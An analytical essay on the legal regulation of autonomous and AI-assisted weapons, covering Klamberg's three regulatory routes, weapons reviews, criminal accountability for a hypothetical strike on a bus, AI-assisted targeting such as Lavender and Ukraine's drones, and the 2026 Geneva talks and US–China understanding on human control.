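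As far as the summary shows, Klamberg's answer is human oversight, with people continuously assessing the formulas in the software. This would catch recurring faults. If reviewers find that the software confuses buses with troop carriers, for example, engineers can correct it before the next launch. The correction would come too late for passengers on a bus that had already been hit. Checking a formula across hundreds of strikes is also different from judging an individual strike.

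That judgement has to be made before launch. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders set out beforehand what a system may do, modelled on the instructions patients leave for their doctors. The directive would at least make someone think the operation through and leave a record of the decision. But patients' instructions often fail when something unforeseen happens, and such events are common in war.

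### What a weapons review can establish

An Article 36 review takes place even earlier. Reviewers can find out whether a munition goes where its makers intend, how often it misidentifies vehicles in tests, and whether it stops searching when it should. They might then approve it for use only against tanks and for no longer than thirty minutes. But they cannot approve the attack on the valley road, because they don't know who will be driving there.

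Tests also give only limited evidence of reliability. Suppose engineers show the software 300 civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a tank. They can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, or ten mistakes per 1,000 vehicles. To support the rate of one in a thousand used above, they would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, in conditions like those on the road. Smoke, mud and enemy decoys would weaken the result. So would other machines. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 paper on AI and legal authority, points out that a military system may have to operate alongside allied forces' systems, out of contact and faster than a commander can intervene.

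If machine learning keeps changing a weapon's software after launch, the weapon that attacks will differ from the one the reviewers tested. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Freezing the software before launch removes that problem, but the ICRC also says users must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. Nobody can fully explain why an image-recognition program labels a particular blur a tank. If the ICRC means a full explanation, its test would exclude most weapons that rely on such programs. If well-tested error rates and known conditions of failure are enough, some could pass.

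### Who answers for the bus

Suppose one of the munitions hits a bus and kills nineteen people. The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do. If the attack broke the rules, the state owes compensation, and generally nobody has to prove that an individual meant harm. The obstacle is finding a court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the passengers' families cannot sue there themselves.

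Criminal punishment requires a guilty individual, and intent is difficult to establish here. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime when the attack is intentionally directed against them. For a disproportionate attack, the prosecutor must show that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The court's judges have generally held that recklessness is not enough. In the road case, the commander, the operator and the programmer all contributed to the deaths, but none of them intended to kill civilians. The commander was aiming at tanks, the operator launched the munitions on an apparently lawful order, and the programmer had carelessly trained the software on too few pictures of buses at night.

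The result is different if the commander had read a test report showing that the software confused buses with troop carriers, knew that buses were on the road, and chose the troop-carrier profile anyway. Prosecutors could then argue that he knew what would happen, but they would need the report and proof that he had read it.

Commanders are also liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. That standard is easier to meet, but a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to close this gap by adapting command responsibility and the law on accomplices. They reject strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault. Their case study is Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza. These systems recommend targets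 to human officers, so the gap can arise even when a person approves the attack.

Nehal Bhuta, an international lawyer at Edinburgh, gave Fleming (2025) part of the reason in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*. Operators may be unwilling to question an advanced machine, or may lack the training to know when they should. If the system acquires targets in a biased way, Bhuta said, responsibility lies somewhere between the developer and the officials who authorised its use, and could become too diffuse to assign to anyone.

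Klamberg was concerned that the wrong person would be blamed. A sergeant who pressed the launch button is easy to identify but may have had no meaningful control over what followed. He therefore suggested that disciplinary processes concentrate on supervisors and others with more control. In the road case this means asking who chose the target profile, who set the search at ninety minutes and who accepted a launch without any means of recall. An investigator can answer these questions from orders and records. Discipline also suits the problem better than a war crimes trial, because military law commonly punishes negligence. The drawback is that armed forces judge their own officers, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody after the Kabul strike of 2021.

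### Weapons now in use

Participants in the debate of 2012 to 2014 mostly treated autonomous weapons as a future technology. Even after formal UN talks had begun in 2017, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem* reported that nobody seemed to have developed or fielded a fully autonomous weapon. That conclusion depended partly on the definition of "fully autonomous". Fleming traces weapons that find their own targets to the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines from 1943.

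Since then, such weapons have come into use on land and in attack. In 2021 a UN panel reported that loitering munitions in Libya had hunted down retreating convoys the year before, and that their makers had programmed them to attack without a data link. This is close to the road case, although the panel did not establish that any weapon acting alone had killed someone. Bhuta cites the drones that Ukraine used in June 2025 to "select, identify and strike" targets deep inside Russia. But President Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones in that month's raid on Russian air bases had its own operator, so it is unclear how much the software did.

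Palladium goes further about Ukraine generally, saying that both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones, with confirmed deaths among combatants. A magazine essay is weak evidence for such a large claim. The ICRC (2026), in an August working paper, still used the words "if developed" for autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Both statements can be true, since a drone that targets a vehicle also kills its crew.

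In much of what people call autonomy in Ukraine, an operator marks a target, and the software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres after jamming breaks the link. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. But the same aircraft might fly under full human control on one mission and search for its own targets on the next. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes a spectrum from systems that need human authorisation, through those that a person supervises and can override, to those that act without authorisation or supervision. The clear division between drones and robots is therefore out of date, and lawyers now have to ask who chooses the target on each mission.

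Human Rights Watch tested the idea of a robot soldier by asking whether it could understand a frightened mother. That test also rests on an outdated assumption, because the weapons armies have built aren't designed to understand people. They match shapes, heat or radio signals, so their lawfulness depends mainly on where, when and against what people release them. Most fielded systems still operate within narrow limits of this kind. According to the ICRC, forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a person able to intervene. The ICRC sees those limits loosening as armies buy offensive loitering munitions, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

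The sociologist Anthony King doubts that full autonomy is the main development. He interviewed 123 insiders from the American, British and Israeli military technology sectors for his book *AI, Automation, and War*, which Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reviews. King found that the gradual automation of military organisations was the larger change. Klamberg's 2023 article also gave more attention to command systems than to the weapons.

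## Whether new rules are needed

No account of the 2014 chapter's conclusions was found, so it is unknown whether Klamberg called for new law then, but he did in 2023. His article that year starts from the principle, stated in the 1907 Hague Regulations, that belligerents do not have an unlimited right to injure the enemy. According to The Regulatory Review, Klamberg examined three ways states could regulate military AI: apply existing IHL, add rules specific to AI, or create new international regimes.

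### Klamberg's three routes

Applying existing law requires no negotiation. Armies would apply the rules on attack to AI, as they must to any other means of warfare, and people would keep checking the software. Enforcement would stay with commanders, military courts and occasionally the International Criminal Court. Most governments already accept that existing law applies to military AI. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in Resolution 79/239 that IHL applies "throughout all stages of the life-cycle" of military AI, which Khachatryan presents as a response to targeting software and drone swarms. The resolution is not binding, and it leaves the difficult questions open. For example, governments that agree proportionality applies to a loitering munition may still disagree about how many of its strikes make up one attack.

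Klamberg's second route would add AI-specific rules to armies' existing ones, especially their rules of engagement. These are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, a government may forbid its pilots to fire within five kilometres of a border simply to avoid a dispute with the neighbouring country. Klamberg proposed writing such orders into the software, which would then permit or block the use of a weapon. He suggested that this programming could become part of the rules of engagement.

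Some orders would be easy to program into a weapon, such as a map of forbidden areas, a list of permitted targets or a time after which it must stop. An order that allows soldiers to fire at anyone showing "hostile intent" is much harder to program, because it requires interpreting behaviour. Changes to orders are also a problem. If headquarters puts a bridge off limits at noon, a munition that lost its radio link ten minutes earlier will still attack tanks on it.

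Armed forces write and enforce their own rules of engagement, and can change them at short notice. Most of these rules are secret, and other states have no right to insist on them. New rules of engagement could therefore quickly help a careful army avoid mistakes, but they would do little to restrain a government that wanted few limits.

A new regime could restrain such a government if it joined. Klamberg considered an arms control or trade agreement, like those used to limit nuclear arms races, under which states would stop producing or selling certain weapons. He wanted a binding treaty because he thought voluntary pledges left too much room for companies working with the US Department of Defense. In 2022 six robotics companies, including the American firm Boston Dynamics and the Chinese firm Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but such a pledge does not stop buyers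 from arming them. Two years later, footage of a Chinese military exercise showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back, and observers identified the robot as a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the Chinese army.

The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness, because limits on autonomous drones would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that needs an operator's approval and one that doesn't may be identical except for their software, and an update can turn one into the other within minutes. The treaty banning blinding lasers has worked so far without inspections, but that was easier because few armies badly wanted the weapon.

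Klamberg's third route also includes new regulations on methods of AI warfare, which international bodies would develop in line with the Geneva Conventions. He warned that these might come too slowly and fail to account for how AI develops. Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and still have not agreed that the resulting rules should be binding, which supports his concern about speed.

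The three routes are compatible. A treaty could prohibit some weapons, IHL could govern the use of the rest, and rules of engagement could add each army's own limits.

### Gig warfare and command systems

Klamberg thought international efforts had focused too narrowly on autonomous weapons, for which regulatory mechanisms already existed. He gave more attention to AI in military command and control, meaning the people, communications and procedures through which commanders direct their forces.

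The phrase "gig warfare" in Klamberg's title appears to borrow from the gig economy, in which an app offers each job to a nearby, available worker. A military version would offer each target to whichever gun or drone is in range. Klamberg may define the term more narrowly, but Ukraine's GIS Arta works in roughly this way. It collects reports of targets from drones and scouts, works out which artillery units can reach them and passes the job to one of them, which earned it the nickname "Uber for artillery". The Regulatory Review mentions a Ukrainian Android application that also shortens artillery targeting time and directs human operators to fire.

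No weapon in this arrangement is autonomous, because a crew fires every shot, but software has taken over part of the commander's work. This affects the choice of weapon under Article 57. An app designed to find the fastest shot may assign a heavy howitzer when a small drone could have achieved the same result four minutes later with less danger to civilians. The gun crew may have received only coordinates, and the scout may not know which weapon will fire. Unless someone has set the software to account for civilian harm, nobody may compare the howitzer with the drone.

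Klamberg listed real benefits of AI for an army. It can make decisions faster, cheaper and more accurate, and on a larger scale. It can connect soldiers and commanders down to the lowest ranks, which reduces the "fog of war", the confusion caused by poor information. Better information can also protect civilians, for instance if a patrol's report of a crowded shelter reaches every gun crew within seconds. Klamberg expected that combining narrow AI with general AI, which would perform tasks at least as well as people do, would speed up warfare further.

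The dangers he identified include greater risk to civilians, biased decisions and a loss of humanity. He also feared that AI would widen the gap in power between states until one side could fight without risk, and that it would make it less clear who is responsible for mistakes.

Speed is probably the most immediate of these problems. Suppose five officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing proposed targets. Each target can get two and a half hours of an officer's time if their staff proposes 20 a day, but only six minutes if software proposes 500. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system recommended in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the intelligence officer was right, a person approved every attack but had little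 chance of noticing an error, and a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not apply. That is a good reason for Klamberg's change of emphasis, though it doesn't make rules on the weapons unnecessary.

### Populated areas and exports

Klamberg returned to the subject in a lecture on 19 February 2025. Washington and Lee University announced in *International Scholar to Address AI, Gig Warfare, and Killer Robots* that he would examine how rules of engagement might serve as a "coordinating mechanism" and how AI would affect armies with different systems of command. The idea suits gig warfare because shared limits in the software could hold every participant to the same orders, even if no single commander follows an attack from start to finish.

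The announcement also mentioned two possible regulations, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in densely populated areas and export restrictions to prevent their spread. It described them as potential approaches, so Klamberg may have discussed them without endorsing either.

A ban on autonomous weapons in populated areas would have a precedent. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits attacks with air-dropped incendiary weapons on military targets within a "concentration of civilians", which includes cities and columns of refugees. A similar rule would settle part of the valley road case, because the commander could not release munitions among people fleeing the villages, however accurate the software was. The rule would need an exception for defences that shoot down incoming rockets, because these defences are most useful over cities. When the United States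 joined the protocol, it reserved the right to use incendiaries in populated areas if it judged that they would cause less civilian harm than the alternatives. A government could object to a ban on autonomous weapons on the same grounds, arguing that a small autonomous drone would cause less civilian harm than a large bomb.

Export restrictions would have to cover software, which is easy to copy, and drones made largely from commercial parts. Existing controls also have gaps. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a state to transfer conventional arms if it knows that the buyer would use them in attacks on civilians, but neither the United States nor Russia is a party. Controls could still slow the spread of large, long-range systems, which few countries can build, but they would not limit how the exporting countries used their own.

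### A partial ban or existing law

The main proposal for a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC has recommended this since 2021. It wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. For the others, it proposes limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces use them. A person would also need to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in time. The ICRC (2026) published a working paper in August on what a binding instrument should contain.

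On the valley road, these limits would rule out the truck profile. They would probably also rule out the more careful attack on tanks alone, because jamming prevents anyone from intervening after launch. Existing law probably permits that attack, so the ICRC's proposal does more than restate the law.

The ban on targeting people is a larger change. IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, and a weapon released over a trench holding only enemy combatants might comply with it. Supporters of the ban answer that software cannot reliably recognise a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and that a machine should not make such decisions in any case. Better technology would weaken only the first argument. The second is essentially the one Heyns made in 2013.

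Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons in 2012, but now supports a similar combination of prohibitions and regulation. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the November talks, it warned that failure to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

Several military powers prefer to rely on existing law. Russia has long said that IHL is sufficient. The United States has argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise, and in 2023 it promoted a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The same year it joined Britain and other allies in proposing draft articles that would largely have spelled out how IHL applies. China has called for a ban, but in 2018 it defined the weapons so narrowly that hardly any existing system would qualify. A weapon would have to be lethal,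 fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expected.

Precise rules would be easier to apply than existing law. Commanders can honestly disagree about whether expected harm is "excessive", but a limit of thirty minutes is easy to follow and a breach is easier to prove. Those who rely on existing law can point out that it already prohibits indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, so a treaty would bind governments that obey the law anyway and would not stop the others. That objection underrates the value of precision, though a fixed limit will sometimes forbid an attack that would have harmed only soldiers.

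Like the military powers, Klamberg thought autonomous weapons could comply with IHL, but he also wanted a binding treaty. These positions are consistent if the treaty's purpose is to prevent an arms race, since a weapon can be used lawfully in every attack and still be dangerous for all sides to acquire.

Sweden has also taken a middle position. In 2022 it joined Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain in a working paper that proposed two tiers of rules. States would give up weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other autonomous weapons so that their use complied with IHL. The first tier would ban far less than the ICRC proposes, because hardly any army wants a weapon that no commander controls. Sweden also voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which passed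 by 152 votes to 4.

### The talks in Geneva

After three years of informal meetings, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, among them that IHL applies and that people remain responsible. At their 2021 review conference, the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they instead told the experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts spent the next three years on a draft, and Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported agreement on a text on 5 September.

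The seventh review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, therefore had to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* recorded the support midway through the week. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words until after four on Saturday morning.

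The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), called this a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described it as a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years. Both descriptions are fair, because states now have a task and a date, but NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the rules they suggest could be binding or optional. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

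Some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this after disappointing talks under the same convention in 1996, and they had a treaty the next year. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The United States hardly used such mines after 1991, which suggests that a treaty can influence states outside it, but in 2024 the United States supplied some to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also come quickly if its supporters went ahead alone, but it would not bind several of the states most likely to use these weapons.

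### The United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

President Trump then met Xi in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen described the agreement as covering major military strikes and noted that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

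The effect of the understanding depends largely on what "involved" means. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target chosen by software is involved in the decision, and so is a commander who releases twelve munitions and then loses contact with them. If the word covers both, the understanding permits nearly everything that armies now do with AI. Requiring someone to examine each target before a strike would be a major restriction, but the United States that same week in Geneva opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules.
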